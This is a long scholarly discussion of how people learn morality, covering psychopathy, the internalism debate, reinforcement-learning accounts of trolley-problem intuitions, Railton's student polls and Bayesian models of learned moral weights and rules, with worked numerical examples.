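If people learn to care about harm by simulating how others feel, someone who does this poorly should have trouble learning morality. Psychopathy looks like such a case. It is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with persistent antisocial behaviour. Many psychopaths understand other people's beliefs and plans well enough to deceive them.

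The neuroscientist James Blair has developed an account of why children with psychopathic tendencies learn very little from other people's distress. When an ordinary child shoves a playmate, the playmate cries, and the crying is unpleasant to hear. After a few such episodes, the thought of shoving someone becomes unpleasant too. On Blair's account, a child with psychopathic tendencies responds weakly to such unpleasant signals, so the association never becomes strong, even if the child knows that the playmate is crying.

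Railton extends this by suggesting that psychopathy "might be a learning disorder". He points out that psychopaths also do badly for themselves. They fail to learn from punishments and losses, and repeat ruinous choices. A purely selfish person with a good model of the world would be more prudent. Railton argues that imagining one's own future pain takes much the same ability as imagining someone else's, so people who are poor at one are also poor at the other. The suggestion is attractive because it accounts for both psychopaths' disregard for others and their imprudence. But it remains a hypothesis, and a lack of interest in the future might produce similar behaviour in someone whose learning was sound.

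Blair also tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral from conventional offences, as most four-year-olds do. In 1995 he gave Elliot Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure British hospitals. The psychopaths failed to draw the distinction, saying that both kinds of offence would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat hitting someone as merely breaking a local rule. He suggested that they answered as they did to impress the people who would decide on their release. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

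In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that answering "wrong" to everything would not help an offender score well. They asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort offences into those that would be wrong even without a rule and those that would not. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of that score did, as did his IQ. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld reviewed a wider range of moral judgement tasks and found only small differences linked to psychopathy. The popular belief that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong therefore has little support.

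This does not refute the learning account, because there is more than one way to learn which acts are wrong. A colour-blind man can learn from other people that ripe tomatoes are red. Similarly, a psychopath can learn from what others say and punish that hitting is the same kind of wrong as stealing, and a different kind from wearing pyjamas to school. He may lack the ability to learn more directly, from other people's reactions. A brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) suggests that this ability is underused and not entirely missing. When psychopathic offenders simply watched videos of one hand hurting or caressing another, their brains responded less than other men's did in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared. Someone who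 can empathise on request but seldom does so unprompted will miss most of the occasions on which other people learn.

Railton reports that early damage to the frontal brain areas involved in simulating feelings can seriously impair moral learning. Dementia that affects these areas later in life can sharply reduce moral sensitivity and self-restraint, even when patients' beliefs about right and wrong stay the same. So feeling seems to matter both for acquiring a morality and for acting on it.

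### Recognising without being moved

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such people. Internalists hold that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. If Ruth sincerely judges that she ought to give to a famine charity, she must be at least slightly motivated to give, even if she is too lazy to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement alone does not guarantee any motivation. Ruth also needs a desire, such as a desire to do what is right or to relieve hunger, and she could lack it.

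Michael Smith defends a form of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a friend convinces Ruth that she should switch her support to a malaria charity. According to Smith, if she is a good person, her motivation will shift at once. An externalist might explain this by saying that Ruth wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Smith thinks this makes her concern oddly indirect, since good people care about the sick and the hungry and not just about doing right. Externalists answer that she can care about both, and that a general desire to do right is very useful to someone who is unsure what it requires. This answer seems reasonable, because when a conscientious person changes her mind about what is right, her feelings often take time to change too.

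Externalists rely heavily on the amoralist, an imagined person who knows what is right and doesn't care, and psychopaths look like real examples. The standard internalist reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that when an amoralist calls an act "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong, as an atheist might call a place "holy". The evidence on psychopaths doesn't settle which description is correct. A psychopath who sorts offences correctly might recognise that pain counts against an act, or might merely know how others sort them. His failure to mention victims when he explains himself, if it is genuine, points towards the second.

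The dementia patients are harder for internalists to explain away, because these patients presumably meant what they said about right and wrong before they fell ill. Depression raises the same difficulty, since a depressed nurse may still believe that she ought to comfort her patients but no longer be moved by that belief. Smith allows for this by claiming only that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are practically rational, and he counts depression as a failure of that rationality. This version of internalism is much easier to defend than the simple one, but it concedes that a person can recognise a moral consideration without being moved by it.

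Railton needs little more than that concession. He lists guidance as one criterion among several and looks for separate evidence that infants' evaluations motivate them, which would make little sense if recognising a moral consideration automatically motivated everyone. He does not have to adopt externalism in full, although his own moral realism leans that way. Doing so would also make his account somewhat less neutral, since many expressivists rely on internalism to support their view. He can say instead that in most people recognition and motivation are connected because of how they learned. A girl who learns that teasing hurts by feeling some of her brother's misery acquires the knowledge and the motive together, while someone who learns it from a list of rules may acquire only the knowledge.

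On this view, the depressed nurse has learned morality but temporarily cannot act on part of it. A psychopath who sorts offences correctly has learned something about which acts are wrong, but his moral learning is incomplete because this knowledge does not guide him.

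## Learning the value of actions from their outcomes

The aversion to shoving that Blair describes comes from reinforcement learning, in which the results of an act make the learner more or less inclined to repeat it. Some psychologists now think this kind of learning explains moral judgements that people hold firmly but struggle to justify, including judgements about acts they have never performed. Their explanation depends on a distinction that computer scientists first drew between two ways of learning from results.

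### Stored values and calculated values

A model-free learner stores a single value for each act in each kind of situation, and revises it by the same rule that lowered the girl's confidence in her uncle:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a boy has no feelings either way about shoving, so its value for him is 0. He shoves another child, who cries, and a teacher scolds him. Call this outcome −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value moves halfway from 0 to −10, which makes it −5. After a second outcome of −10 it is −7.5, and after a third it is −8.75. The boy now feels uneasy about shoving, but the number doesn't record why, and it would be the same if each shove had instead been followed by an equally bad wasp sting.

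A model-based learner remembers what leads to what, and how good or bad each result is. When she has to choose, she works out the value of an act by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. If shoving makes a child cry nine times out of ten, and crying counts as −10, shoving is worth −9.

The two learners behave alike until the facts change. Suppose a shove would save a girl from being hit by a heavy swing. The model-based learner compares the bruise a shove might cause with the broken arm the swing might cause, and shoves her at once. The model-free boy still gives shoving a value of −8.75, whether or not a swing is coming. If he shoves her anyway and she thanks him, an outcome of +10, the value rises to about 0.6. This change comes too late to help him decide, and it leaves him comfortable with shoving in general. To do better, he would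 have to store separate values for shoving someone who is in danger and shoving someone who isn't. Model-free learners can do this, as when someone feels differently about swinging a hammer at a nail and at a shin.

Cushman (2013) describes the standard test for telling the two apart. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as we would expect if it had stored a value for the act. Under others it stops, so rats seem to learn in both ways. People do too. Railton, for example, always flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs, even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb.

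Model-free learning can also reach acts that are several steps away from the reward. A rat finds cheese by turning right in a red room, and from then on, arriving in the red room works as a reward in itself. If it got there by turning left in a blue room, the left turn gains value as well. The rule needs one extra term:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome + value of the best next act − old value)

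In the same way, a child whose insults tend to start fights could come to feel bad about insulting people without thinking about fights.

Model-free choice takes very little computation, since the learner only has to compare a few stored numbers. A model-based learner may have to search through a huge number of possible futures and can make a mistake at every step. It makes sense to rely on habit when an environment is stable and familiar.

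### Why pushing feels worse than pulling a lever

Philosophers invented the trolley problem to compare ways of causing the same number of deaths. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge above the track next to a very large man. The only way to save the five is to push him off, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of pulling the lever and condemn the push, though both kill one person to save five.

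An influential 2001 explanation was that the thought of pushing sets off an emotional reaction, while calm reasoning favours saving more lives. Cushman objects that each side of this conflict needs both emotion and thought. Knowing that five is more than one wouldn't move someone who didn't care about the five, and nobody can recoil from a push without first recognising it as a push. He suggests that the conflict is instead between values attached to acts and values attached to outcomes.

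Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, but most have shoved other children or watched people shove each other in films, and it usually ended badly. So pushing a person has a negative stored value, which stays the same even when the push would save five people. Pulling levers has no such history. A model-based calculation favours saving the five in both cases, but it conflicts with the action's stored value only in Footbridge.

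The best evidence for stored values of this kind comes from harmless acts that look harmful. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and his colleagues had people fire a fake gun at an experimenter, hit a doll against a table, and use a hammer to hit a trouser leg with a plastic pipe inside. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would get hurt. The reaction was weaker when they only watched someone else do these things. If they had been reacting to the thought of an injury, watching should have caused about as strong a reaction.

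A second study linked this aversion to moral judgement. People rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, an act without a bad outcome, and how upset they would be to see a footballer break his leg, a bad outcome they did not cause. Ratings of such acts strongly predicted how people judged sacrifices like the one in Footbridge, even when the tasks were two years apart, whereas ratings of such outcomes predicted these judgements weakly or not at all.

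Switch and Footbridge also differ in that the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. People judge harm more severely when it is a means, even if nobody pushes anyone. Cushman extends his account to cover this by letting stored values attach to mental acts, such as adopting a goal. Diverting a trolley requires only the goal of diverting it, but using a person's death as a means requires the goal of harming someone, and that goal has usually led to bad outcomes.

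Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, agrees about pushing but adds a third system of fixed reflexes, which makes people freeze or withdraw when they expect something horrible. On her account, each system adds weight for or against an action, and the combined weight determines what the person does. She compares pushing the man with flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. Both use him as a means, but people object more to the push because pushing has led to worse outcomes in the past and brings screams and gore to mind.

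Her explanation of side effects differs from Cushman's. She thinks people are reluctant to follow any line of thought that contains a death, and so give less weight to everything along it. Suppose each life saved counts as 1, each life lost counts as −1, and people halve the value of everything on such a line. On the side track, the death and the rescue lie on separate lines, so only the death is halved and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes about through the death, so both are halved and the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

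### Aversion and condemnation

Ayars (2016) points out in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that people dislike many things without thinking them wrong. She imagines Sam, who visits his favourite café every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. The value he has stored for visiting cafés should drop sharply, and he may never enter one again. But he won't feel guilty if he does, or look down on people who still go. The people who fired the fake gun presumably didn't think they had done anything wrong either.

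She suggests that people condemn an act when they find it aversive and also recognise that it breaks a moral rule. This seems right, but it makes the account less attractive. Part of its appeal was that it explained moral judgement using only general-purpose learning, and now it also has to explain where the rule came from.

She also doubts that people's judgements vary with their experience in the way the theory predicts. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, so they should have learned a stronger aversion to pushing. But in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to approve of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge. Judgements also vary little between cultures and social classes, although exposure to violence varies a lot. Children as young as three also condemn the push.

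The learning rule is part of the answer. At the learning rate in the playground example, ten bad outcomes bring the stored value to −9.99, and another hundred hardly change it. People with very different amounts of experience can therefore have almost the same aversion, and a three-year-old may already have had enough experience to develop it. But this only covers differences in how often people have seen pushing go badly. If some boys usually get what they want by shoving, their average outcome is better, and their stored value should stay higher however much experience they get.

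One test is Cushman's prediction that people should mind a typical harmful act, such as pushing with the hands, more than an unusual one that uses just as much force, such as pushing with the buttocks. Ayars notes that the second example is funny, which could distort the answers. She prefers a 2009 experiment in which people were just as likely to condemn pushing the man with a long pole, an unusual way to hurt someone, as pushing him by hand. The same study found that bodily force mattered only when the harm was intended. If people simply added up separate stored values for force and intention, force should also have made some difference when the harm was unintended.

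Even if stored values fully explain the aversion, they are not enough for moral learning. A purely model-free learner avoids hitting people but doesn't represent their pain, or anything else, as the reason. A psychopath may have the opposite problem, recognising that hitting people is wrong without being moved by it.

### Beckoning, waving and boarding a bus

Railton finds the stored-value account promising but is puzzled that the feeling that pushing is worse in Footbridge lasts so long. If the cellar bulb stayed dead for weeks, he would eventually stop flipping the switch. But philosophers have thought about Footbridge for decades, and most of them still have the feeling.

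The comparison with the bulb is not quite fair, because pushing people still has bad results in real life, which keep its stored value low. However, Crockett allows that people can retrain stored values by imagining outcomes. If so, philosophers who have imagined the five survivors thousands of times should have weakened the feeling at least a little.

Railton himself thinks people judge these cases with a model of the whole situation, including the person who acts. When they imagine the push, they imagine how it would feel, how it would look to onlookers and how the pusher would explain himself. They conclude that someone who could bring himself to do it is probably callous. Railton says we can imagine bystanders in Switch shouting at someone to throw the switch, but find it hard to imagine bystanders shouting at someone to push the man.

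He explored this idea with students in his introductory ethics classes, who answered anonymously on handheld devices. Besides Switch and Footbridge, he gave them four less familiar cases:

- In Loop, the side track curves back to the main track just before the five workers. A large worker on the loop would stop the trolley with his body, so his death is a means, as in Footbridge.
- In Beckon, a large man stands across the track, where a signal box hides the trolley from him. If the bystander beckons, he will step forward, and the trolley will hit him and stop.
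- In Wave, the bystander can wave the five workers off the track. Another worker standing beside the track will see the wave too, step onto the track and die.
- In Bus, a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors of a crowded bus just as the bystander and a large man are getting off. If the bystander pushes the man onto the bomber, both will die outside. Otherwise the bomb will kill five passengers, and the large man will survive.

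Railton also asked what students would think of a roommate or friend who had done each of these things. The table gives his most recent results, with the number of students in brackets. He does not report a trust question for Loop.

| Case | Should do it | Should not | Would trust the person more | Would trust the person less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% (45) | 13% | 26% (39) | 18% |
| Loop | 90% (41) | 7% | – | – |
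| Footbridge | 41% (44) | 59% | 0% (33) | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% (38) | 58% | 0% (42) | 79% |
| Wave | 87% (38) | 13% | 20% (40) | 13% |
| Bus | 70% (42) | 28% | 41% (44) | 20% |

In Beckon, nobody touches the victim, yet students responded much as they did to Footbridge. A large majority approved of Wave, which involves almost the same gesture as Beckon, and most approved of Bus, which involves a violent push. So an aversion to a particular bodily movement can't explain the whole pattern. Loop is hard to reconcile with Cushman and Crockett's explanations of side effects, because the large worker is a means and the students accepted his death as readily as the one in Switch.

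The answers about trust fit Railton's account well. Although 41 per cent of students said the bystander should push the man off the bridge, none said they would trust a friend more for doing it. If the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that pushing was right and that it reflected badly on the pusher. Their suspicion may be accurate. Railton cites studies in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on psychopathy and lower on altruism, and one in which people became more willing to push as they got drunker.

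Railton also asked students which of the potential victims seemed closest when they pictured the scene. In Footbridge and Beckon, most named the one who would die. Only 16 per cent did so in Wave, where the bystander does not need that worker to respond. In Bus, 53 per cent named the five passengers. He thinks students imagined themselves among people facing a common threat and saw the push as a kind of group self-defence.

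If distrust of the agent makes Footbridge feel wrong, the feeling should weaken when no individual has to act. Railton tested this with self-driving cars. Of 33 students, 82 per cent wanted cars to swerve to save five pedestrians even if this killed one on a walkway. When the swerve would kill the car's passenger instead, only 38 per cent of 37 students agreed, but two-thirds had pictured themselves inside the car. After the students learned this about themselves, support rose to 57 per cent, and a week later it was 63 per cent. This shows that some intuitions change quickly. But the original difference may have been simple self-interest, which has little in common with Footbridge, so the result may tell us little about why the intuition about Footbridge is so hard to change.

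Railton says that his polls are no substitute for controlled experiments. The students belonged to one professor's classes, saw each other's results, and sometimes answered several questions in one session, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. With 44 students, a 59 per cent majority against pushing could easily arise by chance even if opinion were evenly split, but the 45-point gap between Beckon and Wave is much too large to be chance. In other research about nine people in ten have called the push impermissible, so his students or his wording may be unusual.

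The polls are weaker evidence about what causes the gap. The bystander tricks a man into walking to his death in Beckon but doesn't trick anyone in Wave. Since Cushman lets stored values attach to abstract acts, he could say that luring people into danger has led to bad outcomes before, whatever the gesture. A stored aversion to the act might also make students dislike anyone who performs it, so that the aversion causes the distrust rather than the reverse. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to change what people know about the agent while keeping the act the same.

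People could easily be using both stored values and a model of the agent. Stored values better explain the reaction to firing the fake gun, since the person firing it knows that he isn't being callous, while a model of the agent better explains responses to the Bus case. Neither account implies that pushing the man is wrong, and Railton accepts this. By the end of one term, 56 per cent of his students thought the bystander should push.

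### Good data and a good trainer

Railton argued in an earlier article that moral intuitions deserve more respect because sophisticated learning produces them. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, replied that he and Railton hardly disagree about the psychology. Greene had proposed the emotional explanation of Footbridge and sometimes suggested that the emotion was partly innate. He now thinks that learning plays the main part, as Cushman and Crockett propose, but he doesn't think this makes the intuition any more trustworthy.

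In his view, learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases representative of those the learner will face later. Someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. A good trainer is a source of feedback that rewards the right things. It need not be a person. A rat's sense of taste, for example, is a bad trainer if the rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste.

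Greene also distinguishes between how flexible an intuition is when it forms and how flexible it is when someone uses it. A feeling may draw on years of varied experience and still not change at the moment of decision. A person can decide to push the man despite her horror, but she can't get rid of the horror by thinking of the five workers. Thinking for longer may not help either, if the feeling still affects her final judgement along with everything else.

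Greene then asks which moral problems have good data and good trainers. Everyday problems of cooperation, which he labels "Me vs. Us", usually do. Children get constant feedback about hitting, stealing and lying, and the lessons suit their later lives. Disputes between groups, or "Us vs. Them", usually have bad trainers, because people gain approval by agreeing with their own side. Someone surrounded by people who doubt climate change learns that believing in it is unrewarding, whatever the evidence. Greene adds that when intuitions conflict, at least half must be wrong, though a relativist would deny that.

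Footbridge is an example of bad data because it stipulates that a violent attack on an innocent person makes things better, whereas in ordinary life such attacks almost always make things worse. An aversion to violence is an excellent guide to ordinary life, but someone who relies on it in Footbridge is applying it to a case where the usual connection between act and result is reversed. Greene thinks the same is true of many famous objections to utilitarianism, such as the objection that it would permit slavery if slavery made people happier overall. He argues that in any realistic world, slaves lose far more than their owners gain.

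Greene's title comes from a story about rats that keep pressing a lever after they have stopped wanting the food. One rat, representing Kant, says that pressing is its duty. Another, representing Aristotle, says that no rat of good character could leave the lever alone. A third, representing the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, notices that the pressing does nobody any good and stops, though it feels uneasy. With this story, Greene assumes what he needs to prove. We know that pressing the lever is pointless because the rats only ever pressed it for food. But Kantians deny that the only point of refusing to kill an innocent man is to get better results.

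Railton's Bus case seems to count against Greene's view, since most students approve of a violent push there. Greene replies that the push may still cause the usual aversion, but that the unusual circumstances make it easy to override. He says he would feel better about letting the man fall onto the bomber than about pushing him. His reply is plausible, but it means a poll of verdicts can't test his view, and researchers would have to measure the aversion itself.

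He also concedes that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models rather than stored values. He doubts that this would help much, because people can't adjust an unconscious model at will. If the grammar of English changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would sound wrong for a long time. This is a good reply to the view that model-based intuitions must be flexible. But Railton's students only partly illustrate this inflexibility, because their views on self-driving cars changed within a week once they noticed whose position they had been imagining.

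### Does model-based thinking favour utilitarianism?

Greene goes further and argues that people arrive at consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter, when they apply model-based thinking to morality as a whole. If he is right, Railton's framework would be much less neutral, because the central place it gives to causal-evaluative models would favour one normative theory over the others.

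The argument doesn't adequately support its step from a way of calculating to a view about what is valuable. A model-based learner needs to know how good each result is, but the method doesn't determine this. Cushman himself notes that such a learner could be indifferent to other people's lives, or care more about her reputation. She could also give great weight to whether she has betrayed someone. If Railton is right about his students, they used a model to reach a verdict against pushing. Greene can still say that model-based thinking makes it easier to ask what a rule is for. A Kantian can ask that too, and answer that some duties don't serve a purpose.

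Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, finds a different problem in Greene's position. Greene wants people to rely on their intuitions in private life because this has good results, and to use utilitarianism to settle conflicts between groups. Freiman argues that intuitions will produce those good results only if people accept them as correct, not merely as useful. Greene's own standards therefore imply that people should sincerely believe, in their private lives, that it is wrong to break a promise for a slightly better result.

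Greene's two conditions are a useful test whether or not one accepts his utilitarianism, but they don't define success in moral learning. He defines a good trainer as one whose feedback matches the values "we" hold, whoever "we" are. A town that values racial hierarchy could then be a good trainer by its own standards. To call it a bad one, we need another standard, such as Railton's shared criteria, under which its partiality would be a fault.

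### Trusting a learned feeling

In *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, Gjesdal grants that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers can't conclude much from this. A philosopher who appeals to an intuition still has to give some reason to think it is trustworthy. A chess master's feeling for a good move also comes from sophisticated learning, but if someone changed how the knights move, the feeling would be of little use, even though it might be just as strong.

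Railton accepts most of this modest conclusion, since he regards intuitions as evidence that other evidence can defeat. He differs from Gjesdal mainly in that he is inclined to trust a stable and widespread intuition until someone finds a fault in it, while Gjesdal wants philosophers to defend an intuition before they build an argument on it. Railton's policy seems reasonable for ordinary cases, because almost everyone has had plenty of feedback about cruelty and broken promises. Gjesdal's is better for cases like Footbridge, because nobody has had feedback about pushing people in front of trolleys to save others, so our intuitions about such cases have no record of success.

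Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that people can gain moral knowledge from their emotions even if those emotions are often wrong. Misguided feelings tend to come with warning signs, such as embarrassment about one's own anger, a vague sense that something is off, or a friend's raised eyebrow. A moderately virtuous person who learns to notice these signs can avoid forming false beliefs based on misguided feelings. This would help much less with a prejudice that everyone around her shares than with a flash of unfair anger, because her friends would agree with the prejudice and she would feel no embarrassment.

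Recent experiments suggest that people also learn from outcomes how much to trust different ways of deciding. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes studies in which weighing costs and benefits turned out well for some participants and following moral rules turned out well for others. Both groups increasingly chose the approach that had worked. The effect on their moral judgements was weaker than the effect on their choices, and it was not statistically reliable in the second experiment. Participants' reports indicated that they had revised their expectations about the results of each approach, which is model-based learning, but such reports are indirect evidence of how they learned.

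These results partly support Greene's opponents, since people who can learn when a rule works badly are not stuck with their habits. But the participants learned only from the outcomes in the experiment. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, people received feedback on which behaviours were morally correct, and most settled on the rewarded response within 30 trials. The researchers had deliberately made up arbitrary rules for what counted as correct.

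## Inferring moral rules and weights from examples

Children outside the laboratory rarely get 30 rounds of feedback on one rule. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children. The parents seldom taught moral rules explicitly, and when they did, they mostly said "no!" or "don't!" Yet by age three, children apply rules to people and situations that nobody has mentioned to them.

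Two formal accounts try to explain how they do it. In one, the learner works out how much weight people give to each other's interests, and in the other, what the rules around her forbid. Both use Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with several hypotheses and shifts her confidence towards those that make the evidence more likely.

### Weighing other people's welfare

A girl watches her father lend money to his brother and refuse a stranger. She can't learn what everyone owes everyone else case by case, because she will never see most of the cases. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) suggests that she learns how much her father cares about a few kinds of relationship, and uses that to work out what people owe each other in cases she hasn't seen.

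Their account has three components. The first is a recursive utility calculus, which lets one person's utility include the utility of others. A purely selfish person's utility is just his own welfare. For someone who also cares about others,

utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ α × welfare of each other person

Here γ (gamma) is the importance of other people in general, and α (alpha) is the importance of a particular person. The value of α comes from general principles:

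α = φ + the weights of all the principles that apply to that person

The model has six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people in a cooperative relationship) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The term γ equals 1 minus the weight on self. The term φ (phi) stands for any personal attachment that the principles don't explain, such as falling in love.

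Suppose Omar's weights are 0.5 for self, 0.3 for kin, 0.15 for his in-group and 0.05 for all people, leaving reciprocity aside. Then γ is 0.5. Three of the principles apply to his brother, so his brother's α is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. A neighbour from the same group has an α of 0.2, and a stranger from another group has 0.05. Omar can give up 2 units of welfare to provide someone else with 10:

- For his brother, the value of helping is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5.
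- For the neighbour, it is −1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.
- For the stranger, it is −1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.75.

People don't always choose the option that best fits their own values, so the model sets the probability of an act proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means more consistent choices. If β is 1 and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0, Omar helps his brother 82 per cent of the time, the neighbour 50 per cent and the stranger 32 per cent.

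The second component, hierarchical Bayesian inference, runs this calculation backwards. Omar's daughter Leila sees his choices but not his weights, so she uses Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights)

Suppose she thinks her father is equally likely to have the weights above or to put 0.5 on himself and 0.5 on all people. Under the second, impartial hypothesis, he would help a stranger 82 per cent of the time. When she sees him help one stranger, her confidence in that hypothesis rises from 50 to 72 per cent, and after three it reaches 94 per cent. She can now predict how he will treat a newcomer neither of them has met.

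The inference is hierarchical because Leila also learns about the groups people belong to. The model assumes that each person's weights vary around their group's average, and she estimates the average and the individual weights together. If most villagers she has watched are generous to strangers, she will expect the same of a villager she has never seen act. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that pooling evidence from many settings gives learners a larger effective sample for the general pattern than for any single case. Psychologists call this the "blessing of abstraction". A learner also gets her prior expectations this way, by learning them from earlier cases.

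Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 people, each with one relative, divided into two groups. A learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by her relative and her own group. She quickly inferred their weights but remained unsure about the other group's. Five hundred decisions were sparse evidence because no two were alike and she had to estimate six weights for each of the 20 people.

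### Adopting values and revising them

Leila could know her father's values perfectly without sharing them. The third component therefore consists of meta-values, which are preferences about what values to have. One of them, external alignment, leads a learner to bring her weights close to those of people she values. She chooses the weights that minimise

Σ over people [α × Σ over principles (her weight − that person's weight)²]

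This is a weighted average. If a learner's mother gives all people a weight of 0.1 and a neighbour gives them 0.6, and the learner's α is 0.8 for her mother and 0.2 for the neighbour, she will settle on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Her new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then enter the average too. In the simulations, learners with a very strong attachment to a caregiver copied the caregiver, while those with a weaker attachment moved towards the average of their group. Attachment to a saintly figure made learners more impartial, and attachment to a demagogue could make them less impartial by the same process.

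An average cannot go beyond the values that people already hold. To explain new ones, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add internal alignment, which leads a learner to make her principles fit her feelings about particular people. She minimises

Σ over people [how much she values them − how much her principles alone would have her value them]²

Martin, who gave up his belief that homosexuality is wrong, is an example. Suppose he at first regards gay people as outsiders and puts a weight of 0.4 on his in-group and 0.1 on all people. He knows ten gay people and becomes attached to one of them, a colleague, with φ = 0.5. He then values the colleague at 0.6 and the other nine at 0.1. His principles must assign all ten the same value, and the best fit is the average, 0.15. He therefore raises his weight on all people to 0.15 and lowers his in-group weight to 0.35, so that insiders still get 0.5 in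 total.

The gap does not close, because the formula adds φ to whatever his principles imply. He now values the colleague at 0.65, and a second revision raises the weight on all people to 0.2. After eight revisions, he would place no weight on group membership. People often stop much sooner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice the inconsistency or may choose to live with it. People may also resolve it by treating the friend as an exception or by caring less about him.

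### Moral change over generations

The same team then let each generation learn from the one before. Everyone began with strong weights on kin and in-group. In each generation, a fixed share of people formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When these attachments were random, about half crossed group lines. When 5 per cent of people formed one, values hardly changed. At 15 per cent, the society became impartial after many generations, and at 25 per cent, after three.

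People changed much more slowly when they formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who mostly belonged to their own group. Even at a rate of 25 per cent, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake parochial ones. Without internal alignment, people changed little or not at all, whatever the rate.

In another simulation, an impartial society stayed impartial even though most new attachments were within groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". They argue that an impartial person already values members of her own group, so loving one of them creates no inconsistency. This explanation seems incomplete, because in their formula any attachment creates a gap between feeling and principle. The result also depends on leaving out hatred. When they gave an impartial learner a hated acquaintance, with φ = −1, her values narrowed. A society at war might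 therefore lose its impartiality quickly.

The simulations show what would follow if people learned in this way, but not that they do. Some evidence from recent history fits internal alignment well. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, notes that American attitudes to gay people changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones explains little of the change. Like Railton, he gives more weight to friends and relatives coming out, and he adds that people could not reconcile loving them with rejecting other gay people.

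### The size principle

Many ordinary moral rules, such as those against lying and stealing, forbid kinds of acts, and weights on people can't easily express them. Alisabeth Ayars also relied on such rules to explain why people condemn some of the acts they find aversive, but she didn't explain where the rules come from. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols tries to show that people can infer these rules by general-purpose statistical reasoning.

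Nichols doubts that habit or emotion alone could teach children moral rules. Children don't need a series of unpleasant experiences to learn to respect their elders, because adults can just tell them to. May quotes his remark that "it would be a sadistic parent who opted to use reinforcement learning" instead, but answers that children probably need both instruction and reinforcement. Parents tell them not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, which children might learn when nobody punishes a white lie or is much hurt by one.

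*Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) reports evidence against the view that emotion explains why people judge cases like Switch and Footbridge differently. People still distinguished between such cases in versions written to have minimal emotional force. They also distinguished between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered, a distinction that a stored aversion does not make.

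Nichols's main tool is the size principle, which May illustrates with dice. A friend secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up lower than six. The ten-sided die could produce that result, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so. More generally, when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support:

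P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)^(number of examples)

Suppose a girl at nursery might tear another child's picture, break his toy, knock over his tower or spill paint on his coat. A narrow rule forbids her to do these four things. A wide rule also forbids her to stand by while someone else does any of them, so it covers eight cases. The teacher says "that's not allowed" three times, always about damage a child has just done. The probability of those examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the wide one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the girl first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be 89 per cent confident that the rule forbids only doing the damage herself.

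This explains how children could learn the difference between doing harm and allowing it without being told about it. Nichols applies the same reasoning to the difference between intending an outcome and merely foreseeing it. A child might make a classmate cry on purpose to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm and make her cry as a side effect. If adults object only to the intentional cases, a rule that prohibits only intentional harm is again more probable than a broader one.

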